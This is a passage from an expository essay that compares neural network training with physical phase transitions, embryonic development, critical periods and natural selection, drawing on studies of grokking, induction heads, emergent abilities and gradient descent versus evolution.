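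The most direct test so far of whether grokking is a phase transition is *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, by Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They kept the network the same and varied the size of its task, modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. A larger task meant a clock with more hours. The control parameter was the fraction of all possible pairs of numbers that the network trained on. The order parameter compared the variation in the network's activations along its five strongest directions with the variation along all the others. It was low when the activations were diffuse and high when they were organised. They trained 50 networks with different random seeds for each combination of 13 clock sizes and 10 training fractions, then trained more on larger clocks close to the suspected transition.

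The change from diffuse to organised activations became steeper as the clock got larger. Curves of a statistic describing the spread between runs also crossed at nearly the same training fraction for every clock size, about 0.42 in the second set of experiments. Such a crossing is a standard sign of a real transition. The fluctuations between runs also kept growing with clock size, whereas they would level off if the change were steep but smooth. On a common measure of fit, continued growth scored 16.8 points better than levelling off, and a difference of 10 already counts as strong evidence.

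Bi and colleagues could not determine the kind of transition. One statistic pointed to a first-order transition on the two largest clocks, but the runs didn't split into two separate groups, as they should have if two phases coexisted. The largest clock had only 397 hours, and on much larger clocks the fixed size of the network might become the limiting factor. Because they measured the networks at the end of training, their results are good evidence for a phase transition as the amount of data changes, but not for one as training time passes.

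Two other studies do look at training time. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) measures cascades in the gradients, or "avalanches", in networks of eight sizes. The largest avalanche grows as a power of network size, and the exponent rises from below 1 to above 1 as the network starts to generalise. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) proposes the same exponent as an order parameter for several architectures.

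In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied renormalization to 30 networks that had learned to add modulo 97, as on a clock with 97 hours. Unlike the spins in a magnet, a network's hidden units have no positions or fixed neighbours, so the researchers first arranged the units in a line with strongly interacting ones close together. They then merged neighbours in pairs and calculated how the interactions changed. The exponents from this calculation agreed with direct measurements to within 1–10%, a much more specific result than earlier comparisons between renormalization and deep learning had produced.

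This study's results call for caution, however, because its order parameter, the total squared size of the weights, is not close to zero on either side of the transition. The main experiment also uses networks of only one size, so it can't show whether the change sharpens as networks get larger. Chen, Wang and colleagues treat the number of epochs as an inverse temperature and present their thermodynamic terms only as effective descriptions. Physicists also disagree on what kind of transition grokking is. It is first-order in some models and continuous in others, and in one it resembles the slow relaxation of a glass.

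### Induction heads

Sudden changes also occur in language models that train on ordinary text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow it again. After a passage has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice, a model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". This improves predictions when the text repeats itself, but makes them worse when it doesn't, for example if the next person mentioned is Mrs Potter.

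Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training. To measure how much a model learns from the preceding text, they compared its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump.

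An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form induction heads, because they need one head to build on another's output. When researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models improved as well, and deeper models improved earlier. In small models, removing the induction heads removed much of the ability to learn from context. The evidence for large models was weaker because it was mostly correlational and, for some models, rested on only 15 snapshots of training.

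Olsson and colleagues called the event a phase change, "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting". But the jump was about as large in small models as in large ones, and they did not test whether it became sharper as models grew. The change itself is well established, but it shares only the name with a phase change as physicists define it.

A sudden change during training may not require large numbers of parts. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that training in a simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of the space of weights, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows roughly with the square of the length of the text. Its appearance looks more like the slow escape from a plateau in the logistic solution than like freezing. The analysis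 also predicts the timing, which Nanda and colleagues could not do for grokking.

### Tracking the learning coefficient

Researchers can also look for changes without knowing in advance which mechanism will form. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the learning coefficient, λ, throughout training. They randomly moved the weights near their current values and measured how much the loss rose. A small rise means many nearby weights work almost as well, so λ is low. They marked the start of a new stage wherever the estimate briefly stopped changing.

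Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of a language model with about 3 million weights into five stages. During the first 900 steps, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common short phrases. The first half of the induction circuit formed mainly between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the induction heads formed by step 17,000. They found no important change in the fifth stage. Training with other random seeds gave similar stages, and a smaller transformer trained on a regression task also went through five stages.

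The method improves on the one Nanda and colleagues used by finding the stages before anyone had explained them. But the theory behind it covers only part of the result. λ is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. In the free energy example, transitions always raise λ, but the estimated λ fell while the first half of the induction circuit was forming and again late in the regression task. Hoogland and colleagues call these falls an open problem and their use of Bayesian theory an analogy. The learning coefficient has been a useful hint about where to look, but a stage that lasts thousands of steps in a network of a single size is not a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

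### Abilities that appear in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Its examples included tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores about 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. Steady progress on single digits therefore looks like a sudden gain in the ability to add.

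Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3 models depend on how performance is measured. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance on multiplication and addition improved smoothly with model size. When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a suitable score.

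Du and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that smooth scores can mislead too. One of the scores that Schaeffer and colleagues used, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 100% probability has an average score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% has a better score of 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question. A smooth improvement in this score can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

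The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks on which performance still jumps when scored with a different metric, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the original examples, but not all. Their objection also doesn't explain induction heads, because the bump appears in the loss itself. Nor does it explain grokking, where the loss on new examples drops as suddenly as the accuracy rises.

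Du and colleagues suggest looking at a model's loss on its training text instead of its size. In their results, some abilities stay at chance until this loss falls below a threshold, even when measured with continuous scores. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) also concludes that the loss predicts abilities better than the number of weights does. The loss is therefore a plausible control parameter for emergent abilities, but its predictive power also counts against calling them phase transitions. If large and small models with the same loss perform about equally well, the change at the threshold doesn't get sharper as models grow.

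## Embryos, stages and critical periods

Developmental biologists ask in what order an organism's parts form and whether early events determine later ones. Researchers have asked the same questions about neural networks, but it isn't obvious which biological process to compare training with, because training does work that in animals is divided among evolution, embryonic development and individual learning.

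### Three biological processes in one

A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, so neither skill can depend on much experience. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that evolution shaped and the genome passes on, and that an individual's own learning builds on this. A network that starts from random weights has no such inherited wiring, so training has to provide what animals get from both evolution and individual learning. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for training on labelled examples as the usual "supervised learning".

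Development comes between the genome and the brain. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons each one targets takes about 37 bits. The genome has 3 billion letters, or about 6 billion bits, which is roughly 600,000 times too few. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and concludes that the genome of a large-brained animal encodes rules for making connections instead of listing them. Ordinary neural network training has no such bottleneck, and a developer who reuses a trained network usually copies most or all of its weights. A later paper, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, imitates the biological arrangement with an outer loop for evolution and an inner loop for learning, linked by a channel that carries little information. Its results suggest that the narrow channel favours simple circuits that a network can reuse.

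In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that training may compress all three processes. Under Dale's principle, a brain cell either excites all the cells it connects to or inhibits them all. Their network follows this rule, but training determines whether each unit is excitatory or inhibitory. In an appendix, they compare early training, when units can switch type, to development, and later training to learning from experience.

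They call the analogy only conceptual, and one of their experiments fits it poorly. They gave a new network the unit types that a trained one had settled on. It did about as well as the original method on 20 cognitive tasks, but significantly worse on tasks learned by trial and error. In those tasks, units apparently need to keep changing type while they learn, so "development" doesn't finish before "experience" begins.

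### What an embryo has that training lacks

An animal embryo starts as one cell, which divides repeatedly. Nearly all the resulting cells carry the same genome, but different genes become active in different cells, so some become muscle and others nerve. This process, called differentiation, depends partly on signals from neighbouring cells. In a frog embryo, for example, an outgrowth of the brain touches the skin of the head, and the skin there forms the lens of the eye. In some species, no lens forms if an experimenter removes the outgrowth early enough.

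| Embryonic development | Ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Cells divide, so the number of parts grows | The number of units and weights stays fixed |
| Cells share one compact set of inherited instructions | No inherited instructions specify the weights |
| Neighbouring cells signal to one another | Each weight changes according to its effect on a single loss |
| Most of the necessary information is in the egg | Most of the information comes from the training data |
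| The embryo has to stay alive at every stage | A half-trained network doesn't need to work |

The most important difference seems to be where the information comes from. A chick forms its eyes inside the egg without having seen anything, whereas InceptionV1 would have no wheel detector if its training pictures had contained no wheels. Both processes involve differentiation, because the network's units begin with similar random weights and end up doing different jobs, as an embryo's cells also come to do.

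Erden and Faltings try to add some of what is missing with two learning systems based on developmental principles. These principles include connections that regulate other parts, and variation and selection among the parts of one individual.

### The embryology of a small language model

Kendiukhov compares studying a finished model to anatomy and studying its training to embryology. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) take the comparison with embryology further than anyone else has. They studied the language model with 3 million weights whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each and trained for 50,000 steps.

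Their basic measurement is the susceptibility, a term from statistical physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. Here it describes how one attention head contributes to the prediction of one token in its context. The researchers repeatedly nudge the head's weights at random and calculate

susceptibility = −covariance(change in average loss, loss on the token − average loss)

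The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that three nudges raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on the token by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Damage to the head hurts this prediction more than most, so the susceptibility is negative, and the researchers say that the head "expresses" the token. If the loss on the token fell instead, the susceptibility would be positive, and the head would "suppress" the token. "Suppress" is a little strong, because the formula subtracts the average loss, so a token that the nudges don't affect also gets a positive value.

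Each token in its context therefore has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Wang and colleagues treated these as a biologist treats the activity of genes in a cell. They took 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including computer code, court opinions and emails, and mapped their susceptibilities at training steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. They made the maps with UMAP, a program that biologists use for gene activity. It reduces data with many dimensions to two or three and is designed to keep neighbouring points together.

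The final map is long and thin, and is called the "rainbow serpent" because each type of token has its own colour. Its long axis runs from tokens that most heads express to tokens that most heads suppress. This axis accounts for 95% of the variation in the data, down from 99% at step 900. A second axis, which accounts for under 3%, runs from "belly" to "back". Repeated sequences, the kind that induction heads predict, lie along the belly, and the ends of words lie along the back.

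At step 9,000 the map showed no such layering from belly to back, but by step 17,500 the layers were obvious and the serpent had thickened. The induction heads formed in the same period. Among the repeated sequences, the second axis's share of the variation rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Researchers had already found this change by other means, so its appearance on the map is a useful check on the method.

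The new discovery was a "spacing fin" that sticks out from the lower back. It consists of spaces and similar characters that follow other spaces, as often happens in computer code. The number of preceding spaces rises further out along the fin, in some cases to hundreds. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has a mechanism for counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they don't yet know how it works. Their method of splitting text into tokens probably made the fin more prominent, because it leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

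They repeated the analysis on three more models trained with other seeds. All four had the same long axis, similar layers and a fin, although the heads that did a given job differed. In the first model, for example, the induction heads were the seventh and eighth heads of the second layer, while in the second model, the only induction head was the first head of that layer. The fin also formed differently, with a group of spaces separating from the body during training in only two of the models.

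### Does the picture depend on the plotting method?

UMAP can distort large distances and tends to spread clumped data out evenly. Wang and colleagues therefore varied the number of neighbours UMAP uses, from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and disregarded anything that did not appear in every version.

A simpler method, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which the data varies most. Plotting the first three directions still shows the long axis and separates the repeated sequences, but the fin merges with the middle of the head. The differences that set the fin apart must lie in later directions, each accounting for at most about 0.3% of the variation. So the fin is a much smaller feature than it looks on the map. It isn't an artefact, though, because the average susceptibilities of spaces, calculated without UMAP, also change with the number of spaces before them.

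The embryo comparison contributed less than the paper's vocabulary suggests. The points on the map are pieces of text, not parts of the network, so they don't divide or signal to one another as cells do, and the same text could be mapped at every stage. Words such as "belly" and "fin" describe the shape of a plot. But the comparison was useful as a hint, because it prompted the use of a biologist's way of drawing data and the search for large changes of shape, which is how the fin was found.

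In 1972, the mathematician René Thom proposed that the stages of an embryo correspond to sudden changes in an underlying geometry. Drawing on this idea, Wang and colleagues conjecture that changes in their maps reflect changes in the geometry of the loss. If someone confirmed this, the analogy between embryos and neural networks would rest on shared mathematics.

### Blurred images and critical periods

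In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel closed one eye of young kittens and found that the animals later saw poorly with it. A child with an untreated cataract can also have lasting poor vision in that eye after surgery, and earlier and longer-lasting cataracts do more damage. Neuroscientists usually attribute such critical periods to biochemical changes that make the ageing brain less able to rewire itself.

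Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether networks without biochemistry would behave similarly. They trained image networks on pictures from CIFAR-10. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. After some number of epochs they switched to sharp pictures and trained for 160 more epochs, so every network had ample time to recover.

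The network largely recovered if the blur was removed within the first 40 to 60 epochs. Removing it later left the final accuracy much lower, with up to three times as many errors as a network that had seen only sharp pictures. Blur applied for just 40 epochs did the most damage when it started at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it started late in training.

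Not every disturbance had this effect. Networks that first trained on upside-down pictures, or with the category labels swapped, recovered completely. Adults can likewise adapt to goggles that turn their view upside down. Random noise in place of pictures did less harm than blur, probably because a network trained on blurred pictures wrongly learns that pictures have no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about pictures. Similarly, raising animals in the dark can lengthen the critical period and cause milder damage.

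Achille and colleagues ruled out several technical explanations by finding the same effect in two other architectures, with a different optimiser, and when the learning rate stayed constant instead of falling during training. They then measured how much the network's output changes when its weights change slightly. This sensitivity rose steeply early in training and later fell, and the damage from blur followed almost the same curve. In a normal network the middle layers mattered most. After a long period of blur the last layers mattered most, and the middle ones remained underdeveloped even when the pictures became sharp.

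The comparison with children is looser than the experiment's design suggests. There was too little data on cataracts in animals to draw a comparable curve, so Achille and colleagues plotted their results beside those of kittens with one eye closed. The curves have similar shapes, but the network's is in epochs and the kittens' is in days. The network also has only one source of images, whereas a kitten's closed eye competes with an open one.

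Two of the same researchers and Michael Kleinman later came closer in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), where they gave a network two inputs and blurred one at first. With normal training, the network's units relied on both inputs equally. The longer the early blur lasted, the worse the final network performed, even though both inputs were clear by then.

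### Critical periods in linear networks

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, removed nearly everything else that might cause the effect. Their linear network has two separate chains of layers, like two eyes, whose outputs add up. With two layers in each chain and balanced starting weights, the logistic law from Saxe and colleagues' work becomes

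τ da/dt = 2a(s − a − b)

τ db/dt = 2b(s − a − b)

Here a and b are how much of one component each chain has learned, and s is that component's full strength. The chains compete because they share the remaining error, s − a − b.

If s and τ are 1 and both chains start at 0.001, each ends at 0.5 when nothing interferes. If the second chain is blocked for the first 2 units of time, the first grows to about 0.05, about 50 times the size of the second. Afterwards both grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio stays the same and they end at about 0.98 and 0.02. A block that comes after both have reached 0.5 has no effect, because no error is left to learn from. An early disturbance therefore does permanent damage although the learning rule never changes. With more layers, the larger chain also grows by a higher percentage than the smaller one, so its lead widens further.

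In simulations with four layers per chain, Kleinman and colleagues blocked one chain for 150 epochs. When the block started at epoch 0, the other chain learned everything. When it started at epoch 400, it affected only the components that the network hadn't yet learned, and when it started at epoch 750, it made almost no difference. They also reproduced a 1972 finding by the neuroscientist Ray Guillery, who had closed one eye of young animals and damaged a small part of the other. The closed eye later took over the damaged part's share of the visual field. In the simulation, they permanently removed one component from the open chain, and the blocked chain later learned only that component.

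The two-chain network still gives correct answers after a deficit, so it explains which "eye" takes over but not why accuracy suffers. To study the loss of accuracy, Kleinman and colleagues used a task in which a network is given 2,000 of the 10,000 numbers in a table and has to fill in the rest. Training first on a table with more underlying patterns than the final one caused lasting errors, more so in deeper networks, but training first on a simpler table did not. The damage disappeared when the network was given 3,000 or 4,000 numbers, because fewer wrong solutions then fit the data. Even a deep network, therefore, need not have a critical period.

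These results show that a critical period can occur without biochemistry, but they don't rule out a role for biochemistry in animals. Drugs that strengthen inhibition between brain cells can start the critical period early in mice, and nothing in the linear model corresponds to that. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes the competition between two chains from another problem, in which an entire network gradually becomes harder to train, so networks may learn poorly later on for more than one reason. Still, the comparison with animals led to a prediction about networks that experiments confirmed.

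Other researchers have used networks to argue that early blur is good for vision. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes the idea that newborns' poor vision helps the brain combine information from larger areas of a scene. In 2018 Vogelsang and colleagues reported that networks trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones did better than those that began with sharp faces. They suggested that children have trouble recognising faces after cataract surgery because they missed the normal blurry period. The National Eye Institute has reported on similar research, which suggests that such children might benefit if their vision improved gradually.

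In *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019), Katzhendler and Weinshall repeated the face experiment with the same type of network and the same data, but with a method they considered a better match for the hypothesis. They found no advantage to starting with blur. Results from such simulations depend heavily on how long the blur lasts and which test pictures the researchers use, so they seem weak grounds for advice about children.

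### Waddington's landscape

In the 1950s the biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a hillside. The valley it follows forks repeatedly, and each final valley represents a type of cell, such as muscle or nerve. The valleys have steep sides, so a small push doesn't change where the ball ends up, an effect Waddington called canalisation.

Waddington's landscape looks very like gradient descent on a loss landscape. But a developer defines the loss before training moves downhill on it, whereas biologists have to reconstruct Waddington's landscape from how cells behave. *Drawing a Waddington landscape to capture dynamic epigenetics* (2016) calls it a conceptual help rather than a realistic modelling tool, and points out that a surface can show the activity of only two genes.

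Waddington's hill also differs from network training in that many cells roll down it, and a body needs them to reach different valleys. A training run moves a single point, which represents all the network's weights, and the valleys that point doesn't enter are solutions that the run didn't find.

*Homeorhesis in Waddington's Landscape by Epigenetic Feedback Regulation* (2019) explains that Waddington's landscape also changes as the embryo develops, with shallow valleys forming first, then deepening and branching. A neural network's loss landscape, by contrast, stays the same unless someone changes the data or the loss function, as in the blur experiments.

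Paths can nevertheless split on a fixed landscape. For example, two weights in sequence, p and q, might be trained to have a product of 1. If they start at 0.02 and −0.01, gradient descent takes both to about 1. If they start at 0.01 and −0.02, both end near −1, which is equally correct. Both runs first approach a saddle, the point where both weights are zero, and then leave it in opposite directions. This split looks like a fork in a valley, although no valley has divided.

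In *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023) found a closer match by following the parts of a network separately. They used gradient descent to train a modified Hopfield network on 200 handwritten digits. Each of its 100 hidden units has a "memory", a set of weights that can be drawn as an image. A setting n controls how strongly the network favours memories that closely match the input.

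With n = 30, all the memories first came to look like a 1. They then changed together into a blend of digits and split into two groups, one of which went back to looking like a 1. Later splits produced the other digits, and memories that would become 3s and 5s were identical until about epoch 1,800. The digits appeared in a similar order from run to run, with 1, 4 and 9 early and 0 and 2 last. With n = 3, the memories spread out over nearly all the digits at about the same time, without clear splits.

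Boukacem and colleagues also varied a second setting, which they call temperature. As they raised it, the network lost digits in roughly the reverse order it had learned them, starting with 0 and 2, until only 1 was left. For networks with two memories, they could calculate where the saddles lie, so in this model the comparison with Waddington is more than an illustration. But the branching depends on a particular setting in a small and unusual network, so it is weak evidence about whether a language model's parts differentiate in the same way.

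### Do language models learn as children do?

Kendiukhov considers parallels with children's language learning a useful framework for understanding language models, and there is some evidence for such parallels. In 2023 Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 models with GPT-2's architecture and tested them throughout training on 96 language tasks. They compared the results with the speech of 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years. The models tended to acquire skills in a consistent order, as children do, and some of the stages matched the children's.

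Other stages were not. The models also learned skills in parallel, so even the skills they mastered last began to improve at the start of training. "Stages" here means the order in which the models mastered the skills, not separate periods of learning.

The evidence about single words is less favourable. In 2022 Chang and Bergen compared when children and several kinds of language model learn more than 600 common words. Both were slower to learn words that tend to occur in long utterances. But the models depended far more on how often a word appears, and word length, grammatical class and concreteness affected children and models very differently. The models had only text, whereas a child learning the word "ball" can also see and hold one.

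The amount of language also differs greatly. The models that Olsson and colleagues studied had trained on at least 2.5 billion tokens by the time induction heads formed. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need about 250 years to reach that figure.

Learning skills in the same order is weak evidence that networks and children learn in the same way, since any learner is likely to manage short, common patterns before long, rare ones. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence. English-speaking children often say "went" correctly, then say "goed" for a while before returning to "went". In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network on past tenses, and it made the same kind of temporary error. Two years later, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that Rumelhart and McClelland had expanded the training list from 10 verbs, mostly irregular, to 420, mostly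 regular, just before the errors began. Children's experience contains no such jump, so the choice of training data may have produced the childlike stage.

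## Natural selection and gradient descent compared

Zador's alternative name for training, "supervised evolution", describes the result of training better than its mechanism. Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of offspring, whereas gradient descent needs one network and a loss whose slope a computer can calculate.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
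|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of variants in a population | The weights of a single network |
| Where changes come from | Random mutation, plus the reshuffling of genes in sexual species | A calculation of which way the loss falls |
| What carries over | Genes, but mostly not what an individual has learned | All the weights, including everything learned so far |
| What is scored | Organisms, by survival and reproduction | Outputs, by their error on a batch of examples |
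| What one step reveals | How well whole organisms did | A slope for every weight |

The last row probably matters most. When an animal dies early, its death doesn't show which of its genes caused it. Calculating the gradient for GPT-3 on one batch of data gives 175 billion slopes, each showing how a small change in one weight would affect the loss on that batch.

### Random mutations that add up to gradient descent

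Random changes can have the same average effect as gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved this for a simple scheme in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). A computer mutates a network by adding a small random number to every weight, then recalculates the loss. If the loss has not risen, the computer keeps the mutation. Otherwise it restores the old weights.

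Every mutation is as likely as its exact opposite, and when mutations are small, one of the two usually lowers the loss and the other raises it. Keeping only the mutations that lower the loss moves the network, on average, in the direction of steepest descent, because movements perpendicular to that direction cancel out over many runs. Whitelam and colleagues tested this on networks with 90 and 7,489 weights that learned to reproduce a sine wave. Averaging the larger network's weights over 100 separate mutation runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent.

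The formula also shows how much slower training is without slopes. If σ is the typical size of the mutation to one weight, a step moves the network downhill by about 0.4σ on average. The whole mutation has a length of about σ√N in a network of N weights. For 7,489 weights this is 87σ, so less than half a percent of the movement is downhill. For a billion weights, the share is about a thousandth of a percent.

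The match is exact only as mutations shrink towards zero. Larger mutations can still train a network, but by a different path. The scheme also leaves out much of evolution, since it has no population. Whitelam and colleagues note that methods in which networks exchange weights or change their architecture do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

The philosopher Daniel Grimmer further objects to a second version of the scheme, in which the network also keeps some harmful mutations, with a probability that physicists use to simulate particles at a given temperature. In *Direct From Darwin* (2026), he accepts the mathematics but says that it offers evolutionary biologists nothing, because the rule comes from thermal physics and not from population genetics. He prefers *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023), which starts from a biological model of mutation and reaches SGD as a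 limiting case. That paper also links two separate findings. Populations with high mutation rates can come to favour genomes that tolerate mutation over genomes with the highest fitness, much as SGD is often thought to favour flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm.

### The Price and Lande equations

In 1970 George Price wrote the change in a population's average trait as a sum of two terms:

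change in average = covariance of relative fitness and trait + average change from parent to offspring

Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The second term counts each parent in proportion to its fitness. Suppose half the beetles in a population are 10 millimetres long, with a relative fitness of 0.8, and half are 12 millimetres long, with a relative fitness of 1.2. The covariance between length and relative fitness is 0.2, so if offspring are as long as their parents, the average length rises from 11 to 11.2 millimetres. If every beetle's offspring are 0.1 millimetres shorter than their parent, the average rises by 0.1 millimetres instead.

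The covariance in this example equals the variance in length, which is 1, times the slope of fitness against length, which is 0.2 per millimetre. In the 1970s Russell Lande worked out the version for several traits at once:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average. The selection gradient β measures how steeply fitness rises with each trait when the others stay fixed. The genetic covariance matrix G records how much heritable variation each trait has and how much the traits vary together.

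Lande applied the equation to brain and body size. Suppose, with suitable units, that each has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. If selection favors larger bodies with a gradient of 0.5 and doesn't act on brain size, the average body grows by 0.5 and the average brain by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The brain grows too because genes that enlarge one tend to enlarge the other. A selection gradient of −0.4 on brain size would keep the average brain the same size and cut the body's growth to 0.18.

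Something similar happens when a network trains on one example and its outputs on others change. To a first approximation, the list of changes in its outputs is

−learning rate × tangent kernel × slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs

The kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another, takes the place of G. In the earlier network with two weights in sequence, the kernel was proportional to the product of the two inputs. A step that trains only on an input of 1 therefore changes the output for an input of 0.8 by 0.8 times as much as it changes the output for 1. Selection on the body changed the brain in the same way.

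This parallel is formal, because G describes differences among actual individuals, whereas the kernel describes how one network's outputs depend on the weights they share. Ordinary training does not create a population of networks, but if someone made many copies of a network and changed every weight in each copy slightly at random, the covariance of the copies' outputs, the equivalent of G, would be proportional to the kernel.

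Selection also uses up a population's variation, whereas a developer can keep the learning rate constant for as long as they like. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) gives formulas for a population near a fitness peak. With no new mutations, a starting variance of 1 and a peak with a curvature of 1, selection moves the population's average halfway to the peak in one unit of time and halves the variance. After nine units, the average has covered 90% of the distance and a tenth of the variance is left.

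### How much a universal law explains

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the comparison to nearly every learning method. He writes a step of any of them as

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is usually the slope of performance. The metric determines how far a given force changes the traits or parameters in each direction, and the bias covers effects such as momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps. In natural selection, the metric is the covariance matrix of the traits. Plain gradient descent uses the same metric in every direction, while Newton's method takes smaller steps where the curvature is higher.

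Natural selection and gradient descent share this equation, but it holds almost by definition. The Price equation only rearranges the definition of a change in an average, so no experiment could contradict it, and Frank says that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis". The equation is useful for comparing methods, but it can't show that a network will behave like an evolving population in ways nobody has checked.

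Grimmer calls Frank's scheme taxonomic, since it can label the parts of any method without showing whether evolution could work that way. He asks instead when gradient descent would exactly simulate an asexual population. In his derivation, the variance within a group of organisms acts as the learning rate, and the group's average also drifts at random. The variance of this drift must equal the variance that mutation adds in each generation, minus any growth in the group's own variance.

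With a constant learning rate, that means the noise must be equally strong in every direction. Ordinary SGD fails this condition for the same reason that its noise differs from heat. Grimmer shows that SGD would meet it with the right noise, but that Adam, a widely used adaptive optimiser, would also need a change to its momentum.

### Features as genes or species

In these comparisons, a network corresponds to a population or an organism. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he labelled a rough note, Olah suggested comparing features inside the network to genes instead. He guessed, with low confidence, that if features are like genes, several units may start to detect similar things early in training, after which the best one continues to detect them and the rest switch to other things.

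If features are instead like species in an ecosystem, two circuits that provide similar information compete for a niche. As the better circuit reduces the error, the other has less error to learn from, and its gradient shrinks until training can reuse its units for something else. Olah asked whether larger models would then have more "biodiversity" or larger "megafauna", meaning bigger and more complex circuits.

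In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the comparison with species on networks learning modular addition, a task in which Nanda and colleagues had found that networks arrange numbers on circles. A new network contains faint traces of every possible circle, one for each frequency, but only three to five survive training. Circles that were stronger at the start survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. When the researchers made one circle much stronger than the others, it nearly always survived, and when they weakened it enough, it rarely did. Networks that had more numbers to represent each input kept more circles, as an ecosystem with more resources might support more species.

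"Fittest" is misleading here, however. All the frequencies represent the task equally well, so the survivors lasted mainly because they had a head start, like the first plants to reach an empty island. The circles also depend on one another. A network reduced to one circle could not do the task. With two, its loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. The Lotka–Volterra equations from ecology fitted the measured curves but became unstable when Ding and colleagues used them to calculate a whole training run, and a simpler linear equation did better. Ziyin and colleagues later derived Lotka–Volterra equations for the start of training, when the weights are small, so the two results need not conflict.

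### Two strategies that compete and cooperate

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) report a more revealing test in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained a transformer with two attention layers on pictures of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with its own fixed label. Every training sequence showed two characters with their labels, then a third character from the same class as one of the first two. The network had to label the third character.

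The network could label the character by finding the matching character in the sequence and copying its label, which is in-context learning. Or it could use the association between character and label it learned in training, and look for that label in the sequence. To tell which strategy a network was using, the researchers swapped the two labels. A network that matches characters then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on what it learned in training gives the original.

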